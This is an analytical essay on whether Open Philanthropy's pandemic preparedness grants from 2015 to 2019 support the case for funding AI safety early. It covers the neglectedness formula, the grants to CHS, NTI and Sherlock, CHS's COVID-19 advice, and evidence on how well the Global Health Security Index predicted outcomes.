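# Pandemic preparedness funding before COVID-19 as an argument for early AI safety funding

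## The reasoning and the grants, 2014 to 2019

Pandemic preparedness is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks before they spread worldwide. Between 2015 and 2019, the private foundation Open Philanthropy committed more than $50 million to it. The foundation, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its staff chose what to fund by a method they shared with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find how to help others the most with given resources. COVID-19 then killed over 21 million people, according to *What is effective altruism?*, an introduction to the movement.

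Members of the movement have since cited those grants as evidence that the method works, often alongside their early support for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. In one sentence of *How we rank the world's most pressing problems*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours promises to explain why it recommended pandemic prevention "long before COVID-19" and why it now puts AI first.

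That argument combines four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. The foresight claim is that the funders correctly judged a major pandemic to be a serious risk. The neglect claim is that society was spending too little on that risk, so extra money was unusually valuable. The impact claim is that the grants reduced harm compared with what would have happened without them. The transfer claim is that the pandemic record is grounds for trusting the same reasoning when funders use it to justify early AI safety funding. For example, a funder can be right about a danger and still pay for work that changes nothing, and a grant can do a lot of good in a field that already has plenty of money.

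### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy's staff started from a long list of possible causes and asked the same questions about each. Howie Lempel, who did much of this early research, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the staff asked whether a problem hurt a lot of people badly, whether philanthropy was already covering it, and whether more money could do something concrete (Wiblin and Lempel, 2017, *Howie Lempel on why we aren’t worried enough about the next pandemic*). These criteria are usually called scale, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours copied them for its careers advice, though it prefers "solvability" to "tractability".

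At first these were loose headings. In February 2017 80,000 Hours gave tractability a numerical meaning, the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Where progress is easy a doubling might remove 10% of the damage or more; where it is slow, perhaps 1%. With definitions of that kind the three parts multiply into the quantity a donor cares about:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

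The last factor is neglectedness. A million dollars adds 10% to a field that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.1% to one that spends $1 billion. Real problems can differ even more in funding. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts annual spending at about $300 billion for global health and under $100 million for work on factory farming, a ratio of more than 1,000. To keep the numbers manageable, the charity scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, with two points for every tenfold difference, and adds the scores instead of multiplying the factors.

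For neglectedness to carry this much weight, returns have to diminish in a particular way: each doubling of resources must buy about the same amount of progress, whether the field is tiny or huge. Write *S* for what everyone together spends and *B* for the total benefit. Then

*B*(*S*) = *k* ln *S*, and so d*B*/d*S* = *k*/*S*

where *k* lumps together scale and tractability. The value of one more dollar falls in proportion to what others already spend. Suppose *k* is 1,000 lives for two different problems, one with a budget of $10 million and the other with $1 billion. An extra $1 million saves 1,000 × ln(11/10), or about 95 lives, in the small field. In the large field it saves 1,000 × ln(1,001/1,000), which is about one.

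Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for a logarithm over other flattening curves because we don't know how hard problems are. If a problem seems about equally likely to take $1 million, $10 million or $100 million to solve, every tenfold increase in spending buys the same extra chance of success. Cotton-Barratt extended the idea to whole areas made up of many unlike problems, such as a research field or a set of related policy campaigns.

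The formula is only as reliable as its inputs. A field may be small because nobody knows what to do in it, in which case *k* is small too. Lempel thought one advantage of being a grant-maker was that potential grantees could tell you if there were good reasons for the neglect. *S* depends on what one counts, and deciding what to count is most of the difficulty with pandemics.

### What the funders expected

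GiveWell (2014), the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, published the foundation's first look at the subject in January 2014 and described it as "cursory". It is now on the foundation's site as Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*. It relied mainly on conversations with four people: Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, Tom Inglesby of the Center for Health Security (CHS), and programme staff at the Sloan Foundation and the Skoll Global Threats Fund. The staff guessed that natural pandemics were the largest current threat and that new biotechnology could create bigger threats in the medium or long term. The natural disease they worried about was influenza, especially H5N1 bird flu if it became able to spread between people. They didn't assign probabilities to any of these threats and knew of no systematic estimates.

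By 2017 the warnings were more specific. Wiblin introduced the Lempel interview by naming a pandemic as the natural disaster most likely to kill more than 10 million people in the next 20 years. A repeat of the 1918 flu, which killed 3% of the world's population, would kill 200 million. Air travel would carry a new disease around the world in days, while governments argued over who should help. COVID-19 has since killed more than 10 million people, well within the 20 years. *What is effective altruism?* traces a similar argument back to 2014, when researchers in the movement saw a good chance of a large pandemic "in our lifetimes", a weaker prediction that would have taken decades to prove wrong.

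But Open Philanthropy most feared what Claire Zabel, one of its grant investigators, called global catastrophic biological risks in a talk to an EA audience (Zabel 2017). These were events that would kill or disable a larger share of humanity than either world war or the 1918 flu, with deaths in the hundreds of millions or even billions. Zabel's best guess was that deliberate attacks were the biggest source of such risks, followed by laboratory accidents and then natural outbreaks. Zabel ranked natural outbreaks low because no natural disease seemed to have brought human civilisation close to collapse, at least recently, and Zabel knew of only one confirmed case of a pathogen wiping out a mammal species. Zabel also argued that modern medicine helps and that very lethal germs tend to make their hosts too ill to infect many others. On the other side, Zabel noted that a globalised world spreads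 disease faster and may break down more easily, and that catastrophic attacks had little precedent either. Zabel called these views preliminary.

COVID-19 killed about a tenth as many people as Wiblin's repeat of 1918 would have. It fell well short of Zabel's threshold, and it was not one of the deliberate attacks at the top of the ranking. It therefore supports the broad claim of foresight, that a pandemic with millions of deaths was likely enough to be worth paying to prevent. It gives less support to the claim that these funders foresaw the kind of pandemic that happened, since they chiefly had others in mind. COVID-19 neither confirmed nor refuted Zabel's ranking, because one natural pandemic of that size is little evidence of how likely a far worse engineered one is.

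In the same talk, Zabel compared biological risk with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and thought AI was the greater danger to the long-term future. The biological danger came mostly from people who meant harm, millions of whom might one day have the means, whereas a few laboratories held most of the capability in AI. A defender could develop a countermeasure to a virus without cooperation from whoever might release it.

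People outside effective altruism were also worried about a pandemic. The 2014 investigation based its account on the views of established specialists, and it cited a 2011 report in which the Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center gave the United States an "F" on five of seven measures of readiness for a global biological crisis. Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People* reported in early 2017 on Gates's warnings and on Jeff Skoll, whose fund had worked on pandemics for some time and whose production company made the 2011 film *Contagion*. Open Philanthropy's contribution was to act on a view that many experts already held.

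### The grants

Open Philanthropy started with small grants. It reports giving $300,000 in April 2015 to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of prominent former US policymakers, and later renewing that support with $1.8 million. The panel produced a report with 33 recommendations. Lempel counted a meeting with Joe Biden, then vice president, and several congressional hearings as early signs of success. Another early grant paid for safety training at iGEM, a competition in which students engineer organisms.

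The large sums followed from 2017.

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense | $2.1 million | Advocacy on US biodefence policy |
| January 2017 | CHS | $16 million over three years | General support; an initiative on catastrophic pandemics |
| March 2017 | Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security | $3.5 million over three years | General support |
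| October 2017 | Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) | $6 million over three years | Its biosecurity programme |
| July 2018 | NTI | $3.56 million | The Global Health Security Index |
| November 2018 | NTI | $1.9 million over three years | Catastrophic biological risks, including work on the Biological Weapons Convention |
| January 2019 | Sherlock Biosciences | Up to $17.5 million over five years, plus an investment | A test platform for any human virus |
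| September 2019 | CHS | $19.5 million over three years, later $20.2 million | Policy research, communications, training of young specialists |

CHS, a policy research centre that had moved from Pittsburgh to Johns Hopkins University, was by far the largest recipient. Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for its $16 million grant in *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017): hardly anyone was working specifically on catastrophic pandemics, and there was little independent policy research in any area of biosecurity. CHS relied largely on government contracts, which took up its leaders' time and, Open Philanthropy thought, made it less candid. CHS's *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017) confirms the amount and the purposes.

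The $16 million grant came to $5.3 million a year for three years, but Open Philanthropy expected CHS's annual budget to grow only from $5.3 million to about $8 million. Much of the rest would replace other income. About $1.3 million a year replaced money from the centre's former home in Pittsburgh, and $1.5 million freed staff from projects they thought less important. Roughly half the grant therefore paid for growth, and the rest changed what existing staff worked on. CHS planned to spend about a third of its money and time on catastrophic risks and the remainder on general preparedness. The foundation accepted this split, reasoning that the two need many of the same systems, such as disease surveillance and ways of distributing medicines.

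The second CHS grant looks the most prescient because it came about three months before the outbreak. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* lists it as $20,192,755 and notes that the amount changed in July 2022. The original grant was $19,500,000, according to *CHS*, a page from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. A later Good Ventures version, *Center for Health Security*, lists $19,862,755 after an update in December 2021. Nearly $700,000 of the usual figure was therefore added well into the pandemic. More importantly, if CHS spent the money evenly over 36 months, it had spent only four months' worth, about $2.2 million, by the end of 2019. The rest came too late to do much to prepare anyone for COVID-19, though it could help with the response.

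NTI is a Washington non-profit best known for its work on nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy records the general biosecurity grant in *Nuclear Threat Initiative*, and also records the one for catastrophic risks. NTI built the Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) with CHS and the Economist Intelligence Unit to rate every country's capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. It hoped the index would shame or encourage governments into closing gaps and show donors where to put money. NTI announced $3.56 million for the index from Open Philanthropy, on top of an earlier $250,000 from the Gates Foundation. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security* (2017) records the Georgetown grant.

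The total depends heavily on whether it includes the grant to Sherlock Biosciences, a spin-out from Harvard and the Broad Institute that was developing cheap, quick tests to identify any human virus in a patient's sample. Open Philanthropy's *Sherlock Biosciences* lists the grant under scientific research, but within the part that supports pandemic preparedness. A figure of about $65 million for pre-pandemic giving circulates on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The grants in the table add up to $52.6 million without Sherlock and $70.1 million with it, counting the second CHS grant at its original size. Smaller grants, including one to CHS in October 2016, would raise both totals somewhat.

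The $65 million figure is about right for the total promised, but much too high for the amount spent before COVID-19. If every multi-year grant was spent evenly over its term, and the Study Panel and the index had used all of their grants, recipients had spent about $32 million by the end of 2019, or $36 million including Sherlock.

### Was the field neglected?

The $65 million averages $13 million a year over the five years from 2015 to 2019. *What is effective altruism?* puts US spending on pandemic prevention at around $8 billion a year and calls the field "hugely underfunded", because counterterrorism received around $280 billion a year while terrorists killed about 500,000 people in half a century. That comparison suggests that society had its priorities wrong, but it doesn't show that a private donor's next dollar would do much good. Thirteen million is about 0.16% of $8 billion, and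 if *S* in the formula is $8 billion, an extra dollar is worth 1/800 as much as in an equally promising field with $10 million.

The $8 billion figure is uncertain. The 2014 investigation cited $5.6 billion in US civilian biosecurity spending in 2012, of which only $478 million went to programmes devoted solely to biosecurity. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* estimates US biodefence spending at $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026. These figures cover different years and different kinds of spending, but the 2019 estimate is still about 35 times the narrow 2012 count, and any estimate of neglectedness based on them changes by the same factor.

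Open Philanthropy wrote in 2015, on its page about the first Study Panel grant, that the area had "large amounts of government funding" and "little philanthropic spending." Lempel called the area unusual among the foundation's causes for this reason. The case for entering was that government money left two gaps. Governments can't easily pay for advocacy or for think tanks that hold them to account, and they struggle to plan for unlikely disasters when Congress renews most budgets every couple of years. Zabel described the second gap from the researchers' side, saying that until very recently discussing events with more than a million deaths had been close to taboo, and that people had left the field for lack of funds.

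Funding figures support the claim that independent policy work was neglected. The Sloan Foundation spent $44 million on biosecurity between 2000 and 2010, then stopped. Rockefeller's $21 million programme on disease surveillance ran from 2008 to 2011. Skoll's fund, the only one the 2014 investigation found with a dedicated biosecurity programme, spent about $1.5 million in 2011. Thirteen million dollars a year was about three times Sloan's average. It is also plausible that worst-case pandemics were neglected, but the testimony comes mostly from the people who had decided to fund work on them, and two-thirds of CHS's effort was to go to other work.

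Part of the reasoning did not depend on neglect. Open Philanthropy backed the Study Panel because the US government spends more on biosecurity than anyone else, so better US policy would have far-reaching effects. A large *S* makes this kind of grant more attractive. Had the panel made $5.6 billion of yearly spending 0.1% more useful, the gain would have been worth $5.6 million a year, against a total cost to the foundation of $2.1 million. This is a good argument for advocacy, but it relies on leverage, which the *k*/*S* formula doesn't capture.

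Other donors were also entering the field, many of them after the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum were among the backers of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which launched in 2017 to fund vaccines that companies had little commercial reason to develop. Longterm Wiki's *Biosecurity Organizations*, which compiles figures from other sources, lists CEPI as having raised more than $760 million, mainly to counter natural threats. Some of that money may have come in 2020 or later, but the total is over ten times what Open Philanthropy had promised.

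Effective altruists often discussed pandemics before 2020 and recommended careers in the field, but almost all of the movement's money for pandemic work came from one foundation. Smaller donors who were weighing the same risks mostly chose AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from people who share EA's concern with the distant future, had made five grants for pandemic work by December 2020, totaling $114,000, and had given about 19 times as much to AI. Donors who reported their gifts to Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge part of their income, had given CHS $257,000. Those gifts came from 17 people, and the count extends past the start of the pandemic.

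## What the funded organisations did in the pandemic, 2020 and 2021

By the spring of 2020, many of the organisations Open Philanthropy had funded were working on COVID-19. Its notice from that spring, *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, mentions several years of earlier grants for research and policy analysis and offers support to grantees already responding to the crisis, but gives no results. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* (2020), published in May, gives none either. The foundation saw "hints of impact" in the two causes where its giving was most mature, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare. It described its biosecurity programme as in transition for most of 2019 and singled out only one biosecurity grant, the renewal for CHS. Staff had finished one major case study of a grant that might have had a significant effect and were working on several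 smaller ones, but they kept these internal.

The progress report mainly covered 2019, so its lack of COVID-19 results is weak evidence that there were none. But without reported results, outsiders have to judge the grants by what the grantees said and produced.

### What CHS advised

*How well did EA-funded biorisk organisations do on Covid?*, written in 2021 by John Halstead, a researcher in the EA movement, listed five organisations that EA funders had supported, including CHS, NTI and the Blue Ribbon Study Panel. Many mainstream institutions had got masks, travel bans and lockdowns wrong, and Halstead asked whether anyone had reviewed how these five did. Much of the discussion that followed on the EA Forum was about CHS, and much of that was about individual statements by its staff.

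Critics started with a lecture that Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician and senior scholar at CHS, gave on 27 February 2020 (Carnegie Mellon University, *Coronavirus Thought Lecture With Dr. Amesh Adalja*, 2020). According to the critics, Adalja told the audience that no country could contain the virus and that it would be going overboard for healthy people to wear masks. An interview from the same day, published in Paul Guggenheimer's *Pittsburgh infectious disease specialist* (2020), supports most of this account. "No country is going to escape it," Adalja said, arguing that the United States should shift away from travel bans, quarantine and isolation and prepare its hospitals for a surge of patients. Adalja also said that masks worked in hospitals but the public wore them badly, and that hoarding could leave hospitals short. Adalja expected a mild pandemic, perhaps on the scale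 of the 2009 flu.

That last prediction was badly wrong. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) puts deaths from the 2009 flu at no more than about 575,000 in its first year. Countries have reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO), and estimates of the full toll, modelled from deaths above the normal level, are higher but vary widely. The prediction about containment was also wrong during the period when containment mattered most. Vietnam kept infections very low until 2021 with strict border controls and quarantine, and New Zealand held off widespread infection until early 2022, when most of its people were already vaccinated. Adalja was right about testing, though. Federal rules made it hard to test anyone without a link to China, and he warned that the virus was probably already spreading undetected in American communities.

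Other CHS staff also opposed travel bans. On 2 February 2020, Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at the centre, argued in *Past epidemics prove fighting coronavirus with travel bans is a mistake* (Nuzzo, 2020) that such measures could make Americans less safe. Three days later, in her written testimony to Congress, *The Wuhan Coronavirus* (Nuzzo, 2020), she asked the government to stop denying visas to travellers from China and to stop quarantining Americans who returned from there. She argued that the virus might already be in the country, because thousands of people a day had flown in from China before screening began, and that watching over quarantined travellers would use up the staff of local health departments. She added that punishing China for reporting its outbreak would teach other governments to hide theirs, and that the United States needed Chinese masks and drug ingredients.

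These arguments were reasonable against a late ban with gaps, but weaker against early, strict controls, which can delay a virus even if they don't keep it out for good. The same testimony included three warnings that proved right: that containment might fail, that American hospitals might struggle with a surge, and that the country was looking for cases in too few people.

CHS's director, Tom Inglesby, has a better record. In *How to Prepare for a Coronavirus Pandemic*, published on 31 January, when China had confirmed fewer than 10,000 cases, Inglesby (2020) urged governments to start preparing for a large global outbreak. He said hospitals would need a reliable supply of masks, gowns and gloves, which only a few countries made. He called for a major international effort to manufacture rapid tests. He also wanted vaccines to be produced in several countries, because any single producer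 would come under pressure to vaccinate its own people first. He thought a vaccine might take around a year, and regulators authorised the first widely used ones that December.

Inglesby was more specific before the House Committee on Homeland Security on 4 March. According to the transcript, *Confronting the Coronavirus* (2021), Inglesby wanted the government to promise makers of protective equipment that it would pay for maximum output even if hospitals didn't need it all, and to give companies developing tests a similar guarantee. Inglesby thought the response would cost at least twice the $5.4 billion that Congress had provided for Ebola. CHS had already sent congressional leaders a letter with 32 signatories asking for emergency money. Congress approved $8.3 billion that week, but it was already negotiating the bill when the letter arrived, so it is hard to say how much CHS contributed.

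Reports of CHS's advice to the public in early March are less favourable. A researcher who had looked for COVID-19 giving opportunities for a group of donors said that Johns Hopkins experts advised against homemade masks at the start of the month and reversed that advice by the end. The researcher also said that as late as 6 March the experts weren't discouraging people from keeping their travel plans.

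The hearing transcript is consistent with the complaint about travel. When asked what businesses should do, Inglesby recommended following government guidance but warned that it could change within a day or two. Time reported that the guidance then was to avoid nonessential trips to five countries, and that there were no official restrictions on domestic travel. Julie Gerberding, a former head of the CDC who also testified, was more cautious. She worked for the drug company Merck, which was telling staff to keep unnecessary travel to a minimum, and she thought it made sense to fly less within the United States as well.

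If the critic's dates are right, CHS changed its advice on masks slightly before the government did. Medical Xpress' *Understanding changing guidance on mask use* (2020) dates the CDC's recommendation of masks for everyone to early April. Some specialists still objected. *Masks-for-all for COVID-19 not based on sound data*, a commentary published by CIDRAP, the infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, warned that people might rely on cloth masks instead of keeping their distance.

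Lauren Gardner's team at the Center for Systems Science and Engineering at Johns Hopkins built the map of COVID-19 cases that newspapers and governments all over the world relied on in 2020. People sometimes mistakenly credit it to CHS, a different group at Johns Hopkins.

### Better than whom?

Defenders of CHS argued that its critics were applying the wrong standard, and that a funder should judge CHS by whether it gave better advice than the other bodies that influenced policy. By that standard, CHS could have done badly in February and still have been a good investment if the others did worse. Two of the defenders disclosed an interest. One had worked on biological risk at Open Philanthropy when the foundation first funded CHS, and the other knew many of the centre's staff. The second also thought CHS had clearly made the United States better prepared, but didn't say how.

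The standard is the right one, but a few good or bad quotations are not enough to meet it. To find out whether CHS was right more often than others, someone would have to collect the dated advice of CHS, the CDC, the WHO and comparable think tanks on a fixed list of questions, and score it against what researchers later learned. Showing that CHS's advice mattered would also require evidence from officials that they made different decisions because of it. Open Philanthropy could get only part of the credit for CHS's work in 2020, because CHS had been studying outbreaks for close to 20 years and had a budget of over $5 million before the first large grant.

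In a rough comparison on the first point, CHS doesn't come out clearly ahead. On 26 January, five days before Inglesby's article, Nancy Messonnier of the CDC said that the country should be preparing "as if this is a pandemic" (Prevent Epidemics, 2020). In February the Center for Global Development, another think tank, called for more manufacturing of protective equipment. CHS agreed with the WHO on travel bans, and on masks it was at best a few days ahead of the CDC. CHS seems to have been among the better mainstream voices on hospital supplies, testing and emergency funding, and about average on masks and travel. Messonnier's case also shows how little a correct warning could achieve. In April, Prevent Epidemics cited her warning to complain that the administration had not listened, even though she worked for the government's own public health agency.

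Work done before the outbreak may have mattered more than advice given during it, but again CHS was not the only organisation doing it. In October 2019 the centre held Event 201, an exercise in which officials and executives had to respond to a fictional coronavirus. The US government had run its own exercise that year, called Crimson Contagion, about a new virus spreading from China. Ngozi Ezike, who directed public health in Illinois, told the House committee that the federal exercise had helped prepare the state, which later became the first to validate the CDC's COVID-19 test.

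The Blue Ribbon Study Panel had a more specific claim to influence because it had recommended that the vice president lead biodefence across the whole government, as Gerberding reminded the committee. By the time of the hearing, Vice President Mike Pence was leading the COVID-19 response. But the panel had wanted a permanent arrangement, and Pence's was an emergency appointment made after the virus had arrived. Nothing at the hearing linked his appointment to the panel's advice. In 2018 the White House had moved in the opposite direction by disbanding the National Security Council's global health security unit.

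### The test and the vaccines

The results of the science grants are easier to trace. Sherlock Biosciences was developing tests based on CRISPR, a molecular system that can recognise a chosen genetic sequence. Its COVID-19 test took about an hour. In May 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the test for emergency use, the first time the agency had authorised any CRISPR product.

Open Philanthropy was right that testing was a weakness. Until the week of the March hearing, the CDC was doing nearly all US testing, and a flaw in the kits it had sent to the states had delayed testing by weeks. Nuzzo had warned in February that new tests were getting less attention than vaccines and drugs. But Sherlock's test was authorised three months after the first standard PCR test, and only for laboratories certified for complex work, most of which could already run PCR. Almost all the world's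 testing used PCR or, later, rapid antigen tests. Open Philanthropy had hoped for a cheap, quick test for any virus that a clinic could use in the first weeks of an outbreak, and Sherlock didn't have one ready in 2020.

One grant from before the pandemic is connected to a licensed vaccine. Open Philanthropy had given about $11 million to the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, partly to develop a universal flu vaccine. The institute designs tiny protein particles on a computer and covers them with pieces of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise those pieces. When COVID-19 appeared, the institute's scientists used part of the coronavirus spike protein. The South Korean company SK bioscience developed the result into a vaccine called SKYCovione, with money from CEPI and the Gates Foundation. South Korea approved it in June 2022.

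The vaccine was a scientific success that depended on work funded years earlier, but it arrived too late to give much protection against COVID-19. Most South Koreans had already received other vaccines, demand was low, and the company stopped production within months. Open Philanthropy was one of several early funders of the institute, so the vaccine might well have existed without Open Philanthropy's funding.

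The mRNA vaccines from Moderna and from Pfizer and BioNTech had a far larger effect, and none of the pandemic preparedness grants described above paid for them. A 2023 study in the *BMJ* found that the US government invested $337 million in mRNA vaccine technology before the pandemic, through the National Institutes of Health, the Defense Department and the agency that funds medical countermeasures. That is about five times everything Open Philanthropy had promised for preparedness, though the government spent it over more than three decades. *Which non-EA-funded organisations did well on Covid*, a companion to Halstead's question on the EA Forum, credited CEPI with backing RNA vaccine research in 2018 and Moderna in January 2020.

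CEPI also helped lead COVAX, the programme to supply vaccines to poorer countries. COVAX was less successful, delivering under 576 million doses by the end of November 2021 against a target of two billion by the end of the year.

In a 2018 report, CHS, an Open Philanthropy grantee, listed self-amplifying mRNA vaccines, a relative of the type that succeeded, among about 15 technologies that could help against catastrophic biological risks. But governments and CEPI were paying to develop the technology.

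### Money given once the pandemic had begun

Some of the COVID-19 work associated with effective altruism was funded after the outbreak began, so it isn't evidence for early funding. NTI received $8 million over three years in February 2020. Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support* (2020) records another $500,000 in May for NTI's work on COVID-19, which could include COVID Local, an online guide for local officials. Open Philanthropy also commissioned forecasts from the company Good Judgment after the outbreak began.

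Volunteers founded 1Day Sooner in the spring of 2020 to campaign for human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy people who agree to it. These trials can test a vaccine much faster than trials that wait for people to catch the disease. Britain began the first COVID-19 challenge study in March 2021. By then several vaccines were already in use, and the study measured how infection develops in unvaccinated people.

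A group that started late can still owe something to earlier grants, since its founders may have met or trained through them. But EA funders were not always quick to pay for new work in 2020. In *How we failed*, members of a COVID-19 modelling project recall securing about $100,000 from a funder outside the movement to hire expert forecasters, but neither their university nor a charity could take the money in time. They write that no EA funder stepped in, though they thought their project had arguably done more good than any COVID-19 work Open Philanthropy had funded. They were judging their own project, so the comparison is weaker evidence. Their account of the delays is more useful because it shows how early funding can save time. An organisation that already has staff and money in the bank doesn't have to spend the first months of an emergency raising funds.

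### Airborne spread and the limits of money

A more basic objection is that lack of money did not cause the worst failures of 2020. For months the WHO and the CDC told people that the virus travelled mainly in droplets, which fall to the ground within a couple of metres, and played down the smaller particles that can stay in the air of a room. Keeping two metres apart and washing hands makes sense against droplets, but the smaller particles call for ventilation, filtered air and better masks. Neither agency stated plainly that people could inhale the virus at longer distances until the spring of 2021, when vaccination was well under way.

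One critic on the EA Forum argued that donors could have done little about this, because more money rarely fixes a dysfunctional institution. For example, a donor might pay for aerosol scientists to join the committees that write official guidance, but the agency might still choose the wrong people. The critic still thought some things were worth trying. Five or ten years before a pandemic, donors could fund better ways to identify how a virus spreads, or they could fund a public campaign at the first sign of airborne transmission.

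Open Philanthropy had wanted to make CHS less dependent on government contracts so that it could speak more freely. But on 4 March Inglesby repeated the official view to Congress, that the virus spread mainly through droplets between people within six feet of each other. Independence from government let CHS disagree with the CDC, but it still needed a reason to disagree, and most infectious disease specialists then shared the CDC's view. This weakens the argument that a small advocacy grant can improve billions of dollars of public spending, because that argument depends on the advocates knowing something that officials don't.

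Others thought biosecurity had too few people. Some critics said EA funders should have campaigned before 2020 against risky virus research in poorly protected laboratories, on the disputed theory that COVID-19 escaped from one. A researcher who had worked on laboratory safety since 2017 replied that funders had been paying for such work as fast as they could find people to do it. The researcher thought that even another billion dollars a year could not have bought enough expertise or political will to stop the research in time. The researcher had received some of that funding, and so had reason to defend the funders. But if this account is accurate, biosecurity was short of people more than money by the late 2010s, and an extra dollar was worth less than the field's small budget would suggest.

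## Whether the preparedness index predicted outcomes, and what followed

The advice that CHS staff gave in 2020 is hard to evaluate. The GHS Index, the best-known product of Open Philanthropy's grants, is easier to check because it rated the readiness of 195 countries before the pandemic. Its makers released it on 24 October 2019, ten weeks before China reported the outbreak. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's announcement, *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), put the average score at 40.2 out of 100.

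### From 140 questions to one score

The *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) assesses countries using 140 questions in six categories: prevention, detection, response, health system, compliance with international norms, and risk environment, which covers conditions such as political stability and public confidence in government. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries advised on the questions. Researchers at the Economist Intelligence Unit answered them using only public information, many with a yes or no. They sent the results to all 195 governments for checking, and 16 replied.

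The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100 and took weighted averages, first within each category and then across the six. *Global health security and universal health coverage* lists the category weights that the expert panel chose. In the order above, the United States' score was

0.163 × 83.1 + 0.192 × 98.2 + 0.192 × 79.7 + 0.167 × 73.8 + 0.158 × 85.3 + 0.128 × 78.2 = 83.5

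The preparedness index ranked the United States first. The United Kingdom came second with a score of 77.9, followed by the Netherlands, Australia and Canada. New Zealand tied for 35th with 54.

A country could do badly on something important and still score well overall. The GHS Index's country profile *United States* gave the country zero for exercising its response plans. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* lists that indicator as 13.7% of the response category, so the zero lowered the country's overall score by less than three points out of 100. The zero is odd, because the US government ran the Crimson Contagion exercise that same year. Researchers who relied on public documents could miss unpublished preparations and give credit for plans that nobody would follow.

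On 26 February 2020, President Trump held up the rankings at a White House briefing and told reporters that the United States was rated number one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) later objected to that use of the rankings in *The U.S. and COVID-19*, writing that first place did not mean the country was adequately prepared, and that the United States ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. The 2019 report had also warned that no country was fully prepared. But the United States still scored 76.8 on a version of the index, cited by NTI, that included only indicators relevant to COVID-19, so its high score didn't come from questions about unrelated threats.

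### Early tests against reported cases and deaths

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as of 15 May 2020. It ranked each country on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand people and the share of patients who had recovered, then averaged the four ranks. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th and the Netherlands last. The correlation between this ranking and the index ranking was −0.41, on a scale from −1 (perfect reversal) to 1 (perfect agreement), so countries that the index rated as better prepared tended to do worse.

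The combined measure was poor because it used recovery rates of 124% for New Zealand and under 1% for the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, figures that can only reflect differences in record-keeping. Deaths alone gave a similar result, though, with about 495 per million in the United Kingdom and four in New Zealand. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reports a weak correlation of 0.31 between index scores and deaths per million up to July 2020, again in the wrong direction.

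These comparisons came early, when the virus had hit some well-connected rich countries hard and barely reached others. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the United Kingdom for longer. Early on, higher scores correlated with more reported deaths per person (0.52). The relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reversed by July 2021 (−0.55). Because the correlation changed sign in about a year, it can't show much about whether the index predicted outcomes, and vaccination had begun by the later date.

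### Age and missing deaths

COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and countries with high index scores tend to have older populations. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, dealt with this by dividing each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at American rates:

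ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (reference death rate at age *i* × population at age *i*)

Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected in normal times, whatever the recorded cause. A ratio below 1 means a country did better than the reference country, given its age structure.

Two hypothetical countries show how much this can matter. Suppose the reference country had 0.5 deaths per 1,000 people under 65 and 10 per 1,000 people over 65.

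| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 10 million |
| Aged 65 or over | 2 million | 0.4 million |
| Actual deaths | 18,000 | 13,200 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people | 1.80 | 1.32 |
| Deaths expected at reference rates | 24,000 | 8,800 |
| Actual ÷ expected | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The younger country had the lower death rate, but its death toll was 50% higher than its age structure would predict, while the older country's was 25% lower than predicted.

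Undercounting can hide this again. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that countries in sub-Saharan Africa reported 8.8% of their COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021, compared with 74.6% in the high-income region. If the two invented countries reported deaths at those rates, their ratios would be 0.13 and 0.56, and the younger country would still look more than four times better after the age adjustment. A fair test therefore has to correct for both age and undercounting.

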